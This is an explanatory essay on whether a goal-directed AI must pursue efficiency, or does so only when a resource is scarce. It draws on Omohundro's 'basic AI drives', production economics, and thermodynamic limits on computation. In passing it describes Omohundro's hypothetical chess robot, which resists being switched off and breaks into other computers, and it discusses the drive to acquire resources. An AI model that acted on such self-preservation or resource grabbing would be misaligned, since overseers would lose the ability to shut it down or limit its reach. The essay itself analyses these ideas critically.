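# Must a goal-directed AI seek efficiency, or does that depend on what is scarce?

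## The claim that any goal-seeking AI will want to be efficient

Efficiency in the everyday sense is how much of a result a system gets from each unit of a resource, such as kilometres per litre of petrol or chess games won per hour of computing. Since 2007, some writers on the long-run behaviour of artificial intelligence have held that a machine with a goal will also tend to become efficient, even if its designers never asked for that. Whether they are right affects how to predict what a capable AI would do. If the tendency comes from having a goal, an observer can predict some of the machine's behaviour without knowing what the goal is, but if it comes from being short of something, the observer first has to find out what the machine is short of.

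The claim goes back to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who headed the company Self-Aware Systems. It concerns goal-directed systems, whose behaviour makes good sense if we suppose that they choose actions to bring about some outcome. By Stuart Armstrong's rough test in *General Purpose Intelligence*, an agent has goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, for example, presumably has ice cream among its goals. When writers in this field say that such a machine "wants" something, they mean this pattern in its behaviour, not necessarily any feeling. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal, as a traveller looks for a railway station to get to another city.

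### From the rational agent to four drives

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, starts from the rational agent of economics. This agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number (the higher, the better by the agent's own preferences), and a probability distribution, which encodes its beliefs about what its actions will lead to. The two together yield the expected utility of an action *a*:

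EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, and it can enter one of two tournaments. In the first, it would play ten games with a 70% chance of winning each, for seven expected wins. In the second, it would play twelve games at 50%, for six expected wins, so it enters the first.

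Neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers do not obviously behave like rational agents, but Omohundro argues that self-improvement would lead them to do so. A system that can inspect and alter itself has reason to remove what he calls vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up its resources with no benefit from its own point of view. His simplest example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who could therefore drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Omohundro appeals to a theorem according to which an agent free of all such vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. His argument therefore relies on avoiding waste before it derives any drive, because its objection to irrationality is that it uses up resources.

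The things in question are physical. Anything a system does, whether it computes or builds, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work), and for almost any goal, Omohundro argues, more of these allow the system to do better. He describes rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". Four kinds of subgoal follow, which he calls drives:

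- efficiency, which is doing the same tasks with the same resources but getting more out of them;
- self-preservation, since a system that somebody has switched off can do nothing more for its goal;
- acquisition, which is getting hold of more resources;
- creativity, which is finding new subgoals that raise utility.

Omohundro attaches a rule to the efficiency drive, the "resource balance principle", and explains it with a body that has limited room for a heart and lungs. A bigger heart pumps better and bigger lungs breathe better, but the two compete for space. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the body gains by shifting space to the heart until the last bit does equal good in both. The same reasoning applies to how a machine divides hardware between memory and processing, and to which memories it keeps. It should store in full what it learned from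 meeting a tiger, but it might compress less useful memories or merge them with others, and it can drop memories of events that will never recur.

*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, derives from the efficiency drive better algorithms and data compression, and even atomically precise structures, reversible computation (which in principle need not turn free energy into heat) and a general shift from physical things to virtual ones. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) makes the case more briefly and gave the drives their usual name. It was written for the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which appeared in February 2008. Its abstract lists efficiency last, after self-improvement, goal protection, self-protection and resource acquisition.

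### The chess robot

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In a conference talk in Memphis in March 2008, he warned that even so harmless a machine would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess without power, and that it would try to break into other computers (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He gives a longer version in a January 2012 article on the Self-Aware Systems website. If the robot gains access to its own source code, Omohundro writes, it will try to improve its algorithms, since more efficient algorithms lead to better chess. It will therefore study computer science and compiler design, and try to understand its hardware and build better versions of it. No one has given the robot efficiency as a goal, and it rewrites its search program only to win more games.

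Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds an argument from timing. A system uses resources once to discover and install an efficiency improvement, then benefits for the rest of its working life. Suppose that rewriting the search program takes a hundred hours of computing and saves one hour in every game. After a hundred games, the rewrite has saved as much time as it took, and each later game brings a net gain. The system should therefore make such improvements early, when more games remain to benefit from them. Omohundro (2008) had similarly argued that a system has a strong motive to look for ways to modify itself, because changes that last for ever can bring it very large benefits. He therefore expects systems to try to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count towards expected utility.

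The robot example also brought the argument to a wider public. Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, reports that the journal article containing it became the most downloaded paper in the history of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. He credits the publisher, which made the paper free to read and sent out a press release, and adds that the interest led to a number of articles about it. Most of those articles dwelt on the dangers of uncontrolled AI. The efficiency drive got less notice than the robot that resists being unplugged, which may be one reason the conditions it depends on have had less scrutiny.

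### What Omohundro does and does not claim

Omohundro qualifies the claim himself. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* describes drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his 2007 talk, he explained that a system whose top-level goal contradicts a drive does not have to follow the drive, but that not following it has an economic cost. A designer could therefore build a chess robot that leaves its code alone. On Omohundro's account, the designer would have to add this restraint deliberately, and the robot would win fewer games than it might have won without it.

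The claim also depends on the agent's goals. In 2007 he wrote that the four drives follow for any kind of agent "if its goals are improved by having more resources", and in 2008 that more resources help with "almost all goals". The 2013 text opens by stating that most goals require physical and computational resources, and adds that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. He does not write "all goals" in any of these passages. He makes a much bolder claim about design, since he expects the drives in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design", whether it runs on neural networks or theorem-provers. Readers who remember the claim as "every AI will want to be efficient" have applied what he wrote about any design to any goal.

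He also briefly acknowledges that self-improvement uses resources. In the Memphis talk, he says a self-improving system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". A change that uses more resources than it will ever bring in leaves the system worse off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reworked Omohundro's idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), finds the word "drive" short and evocative but objects that it suggests a felt urge, of the kind people sometimes resist through willpower. He remarks that one would not normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves many of their other goals.

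Bostrom's closest counterpart to the efficiency drive is "technological perfection", the search for more efficient ways of turning a given set of inputs into outputs that the agent values. But he says the agent must weigh the benefits of a better technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with the technology it already has.

### Three things that "necessary" could mean

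Somebody who says that a goal-directed AI must seek efficiency could have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim, which Omohundro does not hold, is that every agent values efficiency for its own sake, alongside chess or whatever other goals it has. His drives are subgoals, and his chess robot would have no use for a faster search program if speed did not improve its results. Armstrong mentions an agent whose goal is "I want to be much less efficient!" He thinks such an agent would not stay intelligent for long, and that it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent, but he treats the goal as one an agent could have.

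Omohundro claims that efficiency is an instrumental goal of nearly every agent. Bostrom states the general form of such claims as the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some things raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An instrumental claim is true only if the thing in question helps the agent reach its goal. How much it helps can vary with the goal and, as Bostrom's words "a wide range of situations" allow, with the situation.

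The last possibility is that the claim is true by definition, because a system must be efficient to count as goal-directed, or at least as intelligent. Omohundro himself comes close to this in a September 2011 note on his company's website, where he defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems "using limited resources". Yampolskiy's *Efficiency Theory* (2011) proposes that improvement over brute force (trying every possibility in turn) is the common core of several concepts, including intelligence. If the claim is true by definition, no observation of an AI could count against it, but it also would not predict anything, because anyone calling a machine intelligent would already have had to check that it was efficient.

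These claims are easy to confuse. A writer may defend the instrumental claim with a definition, or take a machine's efficient behavior as a sign that it values efficiency.

### Two other uses of the word

The same literature also uses "efficient" in two senses that do not concern resources per unit of result. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines both relative to an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient if its estimates show no bias that the observer could predict, and instrumentally efficient if its plans do at least as well by its own preferences as the best plan the observer can think of. Arbital compares the first kind with share prices in a busy market, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can say beforehand in which direction. Likewise, an amateur who sees a strong chess program make a strange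 move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. If the program's only goal is to win, it can be efficient in both of these senses and still use a huge amount of electricity to find the move.

Armstrong uses "efficiency" in place of "intelligence", which he thinks has too many connotations. He treats "efficient agent" and "intelligent agent" as synonyms for an agent that can achieve its goals in general situations. He therefore speaks of the efficiency of AIXI, even though this theoretical agent is extremely uneconomical. Its calculations have no finite bound, so no computer could run it. From here on, "efficiency" means result per unit of a named resource.

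### The rival view

An opposing view holds that a system economizes because something is scarce, and only on that thing, rather than because it has a goal. Two terms from economics help explain this view. A binding constraint is a limit that changes what a system would do, so that relaxing it would let the system better achieve its goal. An opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of a resource.

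Suppose Omohundro's robot plays in a tournament where it has two minutes for each move. It could search for hours and still find better moves, so time is scarce. When it spends a minute on one line of play, it gives up whatever it would have found by spending that minute on the most promising other line. Suppose also that it has 64 gigabytes of memory, that its program fills eight, and that it has no other use for the rest. Memory is not scarce, so the robot gives up nothing by using another gigabyte. On the rival view, this robot has good reason to make its search faster but no reason to make it more compact. If filling another forty gigabytes with stored positions would save it a second per move, it should fill them.

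Some of Omohundro's examples fit this description rather well. He predicts that self-improving machines will keep data compressed in main memory and unpack it in the cache, the small fast memory next to the processor. He introduces the example by saying that bandwidth between the two is limited, which is why compression is worth the trouble.

The two sides therefore agree about many cases, but they disagree about how much follows from the premise that most goals require resources. An agent can require a resource without being short of it. People need oxygen for everything they do, but at sea level they do not ration their breath. Omohundro's claim still applies to every capable AI if such an AI is always short of something that would serve its goal. This is plausible, since the resources in question include space, time, matter and free energy. But a shortage of time is a reason to save time,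 and the easiest way to do that is often to use more energy or memory.

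## What efficiency is measured against, and why one kind costs another

Efficiency is the ratio of a result to the resource used to get it, so it has no value until somebody names both. A delivery van, for example, may do well in parcels per hour and badly in parcels per kilowatt-hour. Choosing a different result or resource can also reverse the ranking of two machines. Suppose one chess program finds a move in ten seconds with 40 gigabytes of memory, and another finds the same move in twenty seconds with ten gigabytes. The first is more efficient if the resource is time, and the second is more efficient if it is memory.

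Paul Heyne, an economist at the University of Washington, thought that naming the physical quantities was still not enough. His Econlib article on efficiency points out that every process is perfectly efficient in strictly physical terms, because the energy that goes into a machine always equals the energy that comes out. An engineer who rates one motor above another counts only the useful work and ignores the heat, and "useful", Heyne writes, "is an evaluative term". Someone who runs the motor in an unheated workshop in winter may well want to count the heat too.

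Heyne then asks whose valuations should count. Economists usually weigh valuations by money, so they consider a plot of land most efficiently used when it belongs to whoever will pay most for it. Where there are no prices, he thinks efficiency is very hard to judge. Nobody pays for city streets or city air, so there is no common scale for comparing the minutes one commuter saves with the carbon monoxide another inhales.

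A utility function ranks every outcome, so an agent that has one does not have to combine many people's valuations. But an outsider who does not know the function cannot tell what the agent is using from what it is wasting. For example, the heat a data centre releases is waste to almost everyone, but not to an agent whose goal is a warmer town.

Heyne goes too far in concluding that the term "technical efficiency" is meaningless. If two plans give the same result and one uses less of everything, an observer can call the other wasteful without assigning a numerical value to any resource, as long as the savings are worth something. Economists have built a branch of production theory on such comparisons.

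### Dominated plans and the efficient frontier

A plan is dominated if another plan achieves the same result with less of at least one resource and no more of any other. Undominated plans make up the efficient frontier. Along the frontier, a planner can use less of one resource only by using more of another or by accepting a smaller result.

The British economist Michael Farrell turned this idea into a measurement in 1957 so that he could compare firms. *The Frontier Production Function* (King, 1980) explains why simple ratios are misleading in such comparisons. A firm can rank high in output per worker only because it uses a lot of capital per unit of output, so a fair comparison has to include all the important inputs at once.

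Farrell's diagram does this for two inputs and one output. For each firm, he divides both inputs by output and plots the result as a point, with one input along each axis. The nearer a point is to the origin O, where both inputs are zero, the less the firm uses to make one unit. He draws the frontier as a curve through the firms nearest O. For a firm at point P, he draws a line from O to P and marks the point Q where it crosses the frontier. The ratio OQ/OP is the firm's technical efficiency. If it is 0.8, the firm could make the same output with 80% of each input.

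Technical efficiency does not tell the firm which point on the frontier to choose. For that, Farrell adds prices. He draws a line through all the combinations of the two inputs that cost the same amount, and slides it towards the corner until it only just touches the frontier. The point of contact is the cheapest way of making one unit. Every point on that line has the same cost, so if OP crosses it at R, the ratio OR/OQ compares the lowest possible cost with the cost at Q. This is price efficiency, and multiplying the two ratios gives overall efficiency:

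OR/OP = (OQ/OP) × (OR/OQ)

Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *Farrell's technical efficiency measurement*, describe the two parts of efficiency as avoiding wasted resources and avoiding misallocation "in light of their relative prices". The usual reason for starting with waste, given by Aparicio (2013), is that one input replaces another at a definite rate only on the frontier, so that rate can be compared with the ratio of prices only there. A firm above the frontier can still save on both inputs at once and does not yet have to choose between them.

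Farrell trusted the price half of his measure less. According to *Economic perspectives on DEA* (Førsund, 2015), he worried that it was sensitive to errors in the prices and to each new firm added to the data. He also saw that a firm may have chosen its mix of inputs for past prices or for prices it expects. This is a serious problem where prices change quickly, as those of AI output have. Førsund adds that the analyst supplies the aim of minimising cost, which none of the firms need share. Likewise, if a machine's behaviour has a low cost at an observer's prices, this does not show that the machine was trying to keep that cost down.

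Both measures also usually depend on which performers were observed. Engineers can sometimes calculate where the frontier lies, but most researchers follow Farrell and draw it through the best performers they have observed. A firm then scores 100% if no other firm in the sample beats it, even if it is far from what is physically possible.

### One hundred parcels

Suppose a delivery robot has to deliver a hundred parcels and can choose between three plans.

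| Plan | Hours | Energy (kWh) | Parcels per hour | Parcels per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 2.5 | 5 | 40 | 20 |

Plan B dominates plan C because it delivers the same parcels in less time and with less energy. In Farrell's diagram, C has a technical efficiency of 0.8, since B uses 80% as much of both time and energy. A robot whose goal is to deliver the parcels should drop C if it has any use for spare time or energy.

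Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B takes an hour longer but uses six kilowatt-hours less. The choice depends on whether an hour is worth more than 6 kWh. If *p* is the value of an hour in kilowatt-hours, the total for A is *p* + 10 and the total for B is 2*p* + 4, and the two are equal when *p* = 6. For a robot with another round waiting, an hour might be worth 10 kWh. The totals are then 20 for A and 24 for B, so the robot should choose A. If the robot would only spend the hour parked in a depot, the hour might be worth just 2 kWh. The totals are then 12 and 8, so it should choose B.

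The wasteful plan C has a total of 2.5*p* + 5. At 2 kWh an hour, that is 10, less than A's 12, even though B dominates C and nothing dominates A. C's total is lower than A's whenever an hour is worth less than about 3.3 kWh. A robot that has eliminated all waste but puts the wrong value on its time can therefore do worse than a somewhat wasteful robot that values its time correctly.

King gives a real example of this from pig farming. Farmers usually judge a feeding trial by how much feed a pig needs per pound of gain and how much it gains per day. King plots feed per hundredweight of pig against days of feeding per hundredweight, which shows how much of one the farmer can save by using more of the other. The cheapest point on the curve, and therefore the best weight at which to sell, depends on the price of feed relative to the cost of keeping capital tied up in the herd. If capital becomes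 more expensive relative to feed, the best weight goes up, and if feed becomes more expensive it goes down, even though the pigs eat and grow exactly as before.

C may look wasteful only because the table leaves something out. Perhaps it is quieter, or keeps to roads where the robot is less likely to hit a cyclist. *Armen Alchian, the most powerful economist ever*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that apparent inefficiency always comes from the observer's ignorance of some constraint on the system. This is a useful warning, because each resource added to the list is another measure on which a plan might do better than the others, and with a long enough list hardly any plan is dominated. But anyone who can add constraints without limit can excuse any behaviour, and then no evidence could refute the claim that the machine wastes nothing. We can avoid this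 by fixing the list of resources before looking at the behaviour.

### Energy, input and time

In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013), Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues list energy, input and time as the three fundamental resources for artificial general intelligence. They want designers to build limits on resources into a machine from the start.

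Energy also covers material resources, including memory, although designers may count memory separately. Input is everything the machine's sensors have recorded since it was first switched on. It counts as a resource because no machine can observe the whole world at once, so each has to choose what to pay attention to.

They emphasize time more than any other resource, and argue that a machine must measure it with an external clock, not by counting its own processor cycles. Computer scientists often describe an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, and ignore constant factors. By that standard, a program that always takes ten times as long as another is just as good, even though it may miss a deadline set by an external clock. Hardware speed matters for the same reason, since slower hardware can also make a program miss its deadline.

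In their vocabulary, a machine is "efficient" if it reduces its use of energy, "effective" if it reduces its use of time, and "learning" if it compresses its input. They treat compression as learning because a machine can only shorten its record of the world by finding regularities in it. They note that English has a word for the drive to learn, curiosity, but none for the drive to save energy or time. This report treats all three as kinds of efficiency, each relative to a different resource.

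They also see that these kinds of efficiency conflict. A machine can often finish sooner by using more energy, or save energy by taking longer, so they expect a Pareto front (also called an efficient frontier) between time and energy. But using more energy doesn't always save time. A robot swimming through a mixture of cornstarch and water can't speed up by pushing harder, because the liquid stiffens under force, so it can't meet some deadlines however much energy it has.

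Steunebrink and colleagues write that it "seems obvious" that a machine must minimise its use of resources. Their reasons are that it could use what it saves for later tasks, exploration or survival. They also remark that a roaming machine on batteries must save electricity, while many machines plugged into the wall need not. This fits the rival view that shortages create the pressure to economise.

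### A program that compiles itself

Steunebrink and colleagues apply their scheme to AERA (Auto-catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a working prototype from a European project to build systems that learn social and communicative skills by watching people. AERA stores its knowledge as small models of the form "A leads to B". If it observes A, it predicts B, and if B is one of its goals, it adopts A as a subgoal. It links these models into chains to make longer predictions and plans.

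Working through a chain one model at a time is slow. When a chain has proved useful and reliable, AERA can translate it into C++, compile it and attach the result to its own running program, so that the same job runs faster. AERA then moves the original models from working memory to disk, and can retrieve them if the compiled version starts to go wrong. Steunebrink and colleagues compare this to getting faster at tying shoelaces. A beginner who already knows the whole routine may take ten seconds, and gets down to three through practice, with no new knowledge.

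Self-compilation saves time and working memory but uses more storage. It is not an improvement by the test of dominance, because the compiled system does worse than the original on one resource. Steunebrink and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that time is more precious than working memory, and working memory more precious than storage. They write that self-compilation leads to better use of resources "when weighed by preciousness".

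Ranking time above storage is reasonable for most computers, but it is an assumption about the machine's situation. On a probe with a full disk and nothing urgent to do, the opposite ranking might hold, and AERA should leave its models as they are. The ranking also settles every case only if even the smallest saving of time outweighs any amount of storage. If that is too strict, the machine has to know how many gigabytes of storage one second is worth, as the delivery robot had to know how many kilowatt-hours one hour was worth. Steunebrink and colleagues do not give such a rate or report how much time or storage self-compilation takes in practice.

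AERA has to search its models for chains worth compiling, which takes time it could spend on its current task. Compiled code is also a black box that the system cannot easily revise. Steunebrink and colleagues therefore recommend compiling only proven skills, preferably when the machine's users have disconnected it for the night and it can do nothing else. They call this "dreaming". Compiling takes just as long at night, but it displaces less of the machine's other work.

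### Why speed costs energy

One might hope that better engineering will eventually remove such conflicts, so that a machine could be as fast and as frugal as anyone likes. Physics rules this out for some of them. The best-known limit is named after the physicist Rolf Landauer and concerns erasing information. A machine that irreversibly erases one bit must give off at least this much energy as heat:

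*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the minimum is roughly 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One kilowatt-hour would therefore be enough for about 10²⁷ erasures. Today's chips use far more than the minimum for each operation.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A random bit can be 0 or 1, and after the erasure it is certainly 0. Its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, falls by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so something else has to gain at least as much. If the surroundings at temperature *T* take it up, they gain at least *T* times *k* ln 2 of heat, and the machine has to supply that energy. Each erasure takes less energy in colder surroundings.

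A computer can avoid most erasures. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe the standard method. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle, only setting up the input and writing the output have to use energy. This is the reversible computation that Omohundro expects efficient machines to adopt. It saves energy but takes more memory and time, because the machine has to store the intermediate results and retrace its steps.

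Landauer's formula also leaves out speed. It gives the energy needed for an ideal erasure, which would have to go infinitely slowly. A real device must drive the process forward against something like friction, and the faster it goes, the more energy it loses. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) describe this in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, a reply to Sandberg and his co-authors. They write that in the most physically realistic models of computation, the entropy this friction generates per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A machine that halves the time for each step therefore doubles the entropy that friction generates in each step.

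It does not follow that the slowest computer is the most frugal. Errors creep in as time passes, and correcting them means erasing bits. If errors arrive at a steady rate, an operation that takes time *t* has a total cost of

cost(*t*) = *a*/*t* + *bt*

where *a* stands for the friction and *b* for the errors. The cost is lowest at *t* = √(*a*/*b*), where the two terms are equal. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the best time is 2 and the cost is 4. Working twice as fast or twice as slowly raises the cost to 5.

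Bennett and colleagues note that this optimum sets the right speed only if the machine is limited by the supply that computation uses up, "and not for example computer hardware". A civilisation with plenty of energy and few computers should run them faster than that and accept the friction. So even at the limits of physics, the most efficient speed depends on which resource is scarce.

### Waiting for a colder universe

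Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković take the trade-off between energy and time to its extreme. They start with a question usually credited to the physicist Enrico Fermi: why has nobody seen any sign of aliens in such a large and old universe? They suggest that aliens appeared early, took over large regions of space and are now dormant. This is called the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that aestivate, or sleep through a hot summer.

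The argument depends on the temperature in Landauer's formula. In the long run, the coldest place a civilisation can send its waste heat will be the background radiation that fills space, which is now at about 3 kelvins and cools as the universe expands. If each erasure needs energy in proportion to temperature, a joule can power more computation the longer its owner waits. The gain eventually stops because the accelerating expansion of the universe produces a faint radiation of its own, at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will have cooled to this level in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, would power more computation than the entire observable universe would if converted now.

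A civilisation that gains by waiting for the sky to cool would not wait forever, because once the sky reaches this final temperature, waiting longer would gain it nothing.

A civilisation that has woken up still has to choose how fast to compute. Its own activity warms it, and the heat a body radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. A civilisation that uses energy at a rate *P* therefore settles at a temperature proportional to *P*^(1/4), as long as its own heat outweighs that of the sky. The energy needed for each erasure rises in the same proportion, so the number of erasures it gets from a fixed stock of energy is proportional to *P*^(−1/4). If it uses energy 10,000 times more slowly, it gets ten times as much computing done from the same stock.

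Sandberg and colleagues apply this to the energy in a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies. A civilisation that had to finish before the protons in its matter decayed could erase about 10⁸⁰ bits. A more patient one, running at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, could erase 10⁹³. The one that uses the least energy per erasure could reach 10¹¹⁵, but it would have to pause for a hundred quadrillion years after each bit. Using energy this efficiently means using time extremely inefficiently. They accept the delay because time is plentiful in the far future, and because minds running on slow computers would not notice it. They add that a civilisation with a deadline should spread its energy over the time it has and, in their words, "burn the candle at both ends".

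Bennett and colleagues reject the main conclusion because they think it is based on the wrong resource. They argue that a civilisation uses up negentropy when it erases bits. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum possible for its energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit at any temperature. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed for erasure, which depends on the sky's temperature only if the civilisation sends its entropy there.

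Their alternative uses two bodies at different temperatures, both under the civilisation's control. As heat flows from the hot body to the cold one, an engine between them can do work. The work pushes the entropy of the random bits into the colder body, and the civilisation can continue until the two temperatures are equal. The total number of erasures is

*N* = (*S*max − *S*) ÷ ln 2

where *S* is the combined entropy of the two bodies at the start and *S*max is their entropy at the end, both in units of *k*. The temperature of the sky does not appear. Today's universe is full of hot and cold things that have not yet evened out, so a civilisation could compute now and lose nothing by it.

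Waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. The only difference left would then be the one in temperature between its own matter and the sky. Suppose the matter is at 100 kelvins while the sky cools from 50 kelvins to 1. Under the formula Bennett and colleagues derive for this case, a civilisation that waited until the end would get about 300 times as many erasures as one that used each small difference as it arose. They add that even then the civilisation could wall off parts of the sky as a fresh supply for as long as it had matter for containers. They see the cooling of the universe as an extra reason to seize as much of it as possible, including the parts that look worthless.

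Sandberg and colleagues anticipated part of this. They mention that a civilisation could use something other than energy to erase information, but they assume it would have to do work to create a supply unless it found one in nature. Bennett and colleagues reply that nature is full of such supplies. They seem to have the stronger case on the thermodynamics, because they start from the more basic law and derive Landauer's formula as a special case. Their own model supports an incentive to wait at a late stage, but they say it is unclear whether even that incentive would survive in a more realistic model of the universe.

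The two groups agree on the physics of a single erasure and on the aim of getting as much computation as possible, but they disagree about which resource is scarce. That disagreement alone changes the advice from sleeping for a trillion years to starting work at once and taking everything within reach. In Omohundro's terms, sleeping gives more weight to the efficiency drive, while starting at once gives more weight to the drive to acquire resources.

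### What "be efficient" leaves open

Efficiency can be scored without prices. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, developed a way to do this for public programmes whose results nobody sells. One example is a federal education programme in the United States, where the inputs include teachers' hours and the results include arithmetic scores and the ability to tread water. The method gives each school the weights on inputs and results that maximise its score, provided no school in the programme would score above 100% with the same weights.

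With the parcels, this lets the delivery robot give plan A a score of 100% by counting only time. Counting only energy would give B 100% and A 40%, since B does the same job with 4 kWh instead of 10. Plan C cannot score above 80% whatever the weights, because it uses a quarter more time and a quarter more energy than B. The method can therefore show that C is inefficient without using any prices, but it has to rate both A and B as efficient.

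Even the verdict on C depends on an assumption, which Charnes and colleagues state, that reducing any input has some value, though they don't need to know how much. But that value can be zero, as it was for the chess robot that had 64 gigabytes of memory and needed only eight. A new version of its program that played just as well in six gigabytes would dominate the old one, yet the robot would gain nothing by installing it.

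A general instruction to be efficient requires much more than removing waste. A robot that receives it still has to choose between A and B, and the instruction doesn't specify how much an hour is worth. Omohundro writes that autonomous systems will try to make "every moment of existence" count, as well as every joule, atom and bit of storage, but no machine can minimize its use of all four at once. His theory addresses this through its resource balance principle, under which agents judge every resource by what it adds to expected utility instead of trying to use as little as possible. The goal therefore determines how much each resource is worth, which the instruction leaves unspecified.

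How much energy an hour is worth depends on the situation as well as the goal. The same goal of delivering parcels made an hour worth 10 kWh on a busy day and 2 kWh on a quiet one. An observer who knows only that a robot is capable and has the goal of delivering parcels can predict that it will not stay with plan C for long, provided that time or energy is useful to it and switching takes little of either. To predict whether it will choose A or B, the observer also has to know what else the robot could do with the hour.

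## How scarcity turns a goal into pressure to economise

The delivery robot had a reason to save an hour on a busy day, because it could use the hour to deliver more parcels. Omohundro's argument for the efficiency drive generalises from cases like this, and it has four steps:

1. Most goals require resources, such as energy, matter, computing and time.
2. A machine has a limited stock of each resource, too small for everything that would serve its goal.
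3. If the machine does one job with fewer units, it can use the units it saves on another job that serves the goal.
4. The machine pays for an improvement once, and then saves units on every later job.

Omohundro relies on one remark, that more resources usually make better outcomes possible, to support both the claim that the stock of resources is too small and the claim that the machine will have a use for the units it saves. The remark is true of a particular machine only if that machine could still use another unit.

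### The price of one more unit

Suppose a machine divides *R* units of a resource, say hours of computing, among several subsystems. Subsystem *i* gets *r*ᵢ units and contributes *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) to the goal. The machine's problem is to

maximise Σ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ), subject to Σ *r*ᵢ ≤ *R*

Assume that each further unit helps a subsystem less than the one before. As with the space for the heart and lungs, the best division is the one in which a further unit would add the same everywhere:

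*u*₁′(*r*₁) = *u*₂′(*r*₂) = … = λ

Here *u*ᵢ′ is the marginal value, the amount that a small extra quantity adds per unit. The common value λ is the shadow price of the resource, the amount by which one more unit in the stock would advance the goal. A subsystem in which even the first unit would add less than λ gets nothing. The equation is Omohundro's resource balance principle, which he gives only in words.

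The solution also has to satisfy a condition on whatever the machine leaves unused:

λ × (*R* − Σ *r*ᵢ) = 0

If anything is left over, the shadow price must be zero.

Suppose the machine has eight units to divide between two subsystems, and the total is 3 ln *r*₁ + ln *r*₂, where ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal values are 3/*r*₁ and 1/*r*₂. They are equal when *r*₁ is three times *r*₂, so the machine should set *r*₁ = 6 and *r*₂ = 2, and the shadow price is 3/6 = 0.5. If it split the units evenly, the marginal values would be 0.75 and 0.25, and it would gain by shifting units to the first subsystem.

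The shadow price also shows what a saving is worth. Suppose the machine finds a way to run the first subsystem on 10% fewer units with no loss of quality. That frees 0.6 of a unit, which adds about 0.3 to the total at 0.5 per unit, so the machine has a reason to adopt the improvement.

Now suppose that the first subsystem can use at most three units and the second at most one. The machine gives them those amounts and has four of its eight units left over. A ninth unit would not help it achieve its goal, so the shadow price is zero. The same 10% improvement frees 0.3 of a unit, but this only raises the surplus from 4 to 4.3. The machine still needs the resource for its goal, but it is no longer under pressure to economise on it.

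In this example the pressure to economise disappears abruptly. The capped machine's shadow price is about 1 when it has slightly less than four units, which is higher than the uncapped machine's shadow price with eight, but it drops to zero when the capped machine has slightly more than four. After a small delivery of hardware, an observer would have to change their prediction completely, although the machine and its goal had stayed the same.

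The resource balance principle holds whether resources are scarce or in surplus, because the marginal values in a machine with a surplus are also equal, at zero. A machine can therefore follow this rule for dividing a stock perfectly without having any reason to save. Omohundro's stronger prediction, that a system will try to make every joule, atom and bit count, requires energy, matter and storage each to have a positive shadow price. For the chess robot with 64 gigabytes of memory and a two-minute limit on each move, time has a positive shadow price, while memory has a shadow price of zero.

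A surplus today can be useful tomorrow if the resource can be stored. A robot with a full battery and a long journey ahead should take the journey into account when it decides how much a kilowatt-hour is worth. Computing time cannot be stored, so spare computing time tonight may be worth nothing even to a machine that will be short of it in the morning, unless the machine can use it to do work in advance, such as improving its own program.

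### When an improvement pays for itself

If an improvement costs *K* units and saves *s* units on each of *N* remaining tasks, it pays only if

*sN* > *K*

and the machine has a use for the units it saves. With a cost of 50 hours of computing and a saving of two hours per task, the machine breaks even after 25 tasks, and the gain begins after that. If it has a hundred tasks left, it ends up 150 hours ahead. If it has twenty, it should leave its program alone.

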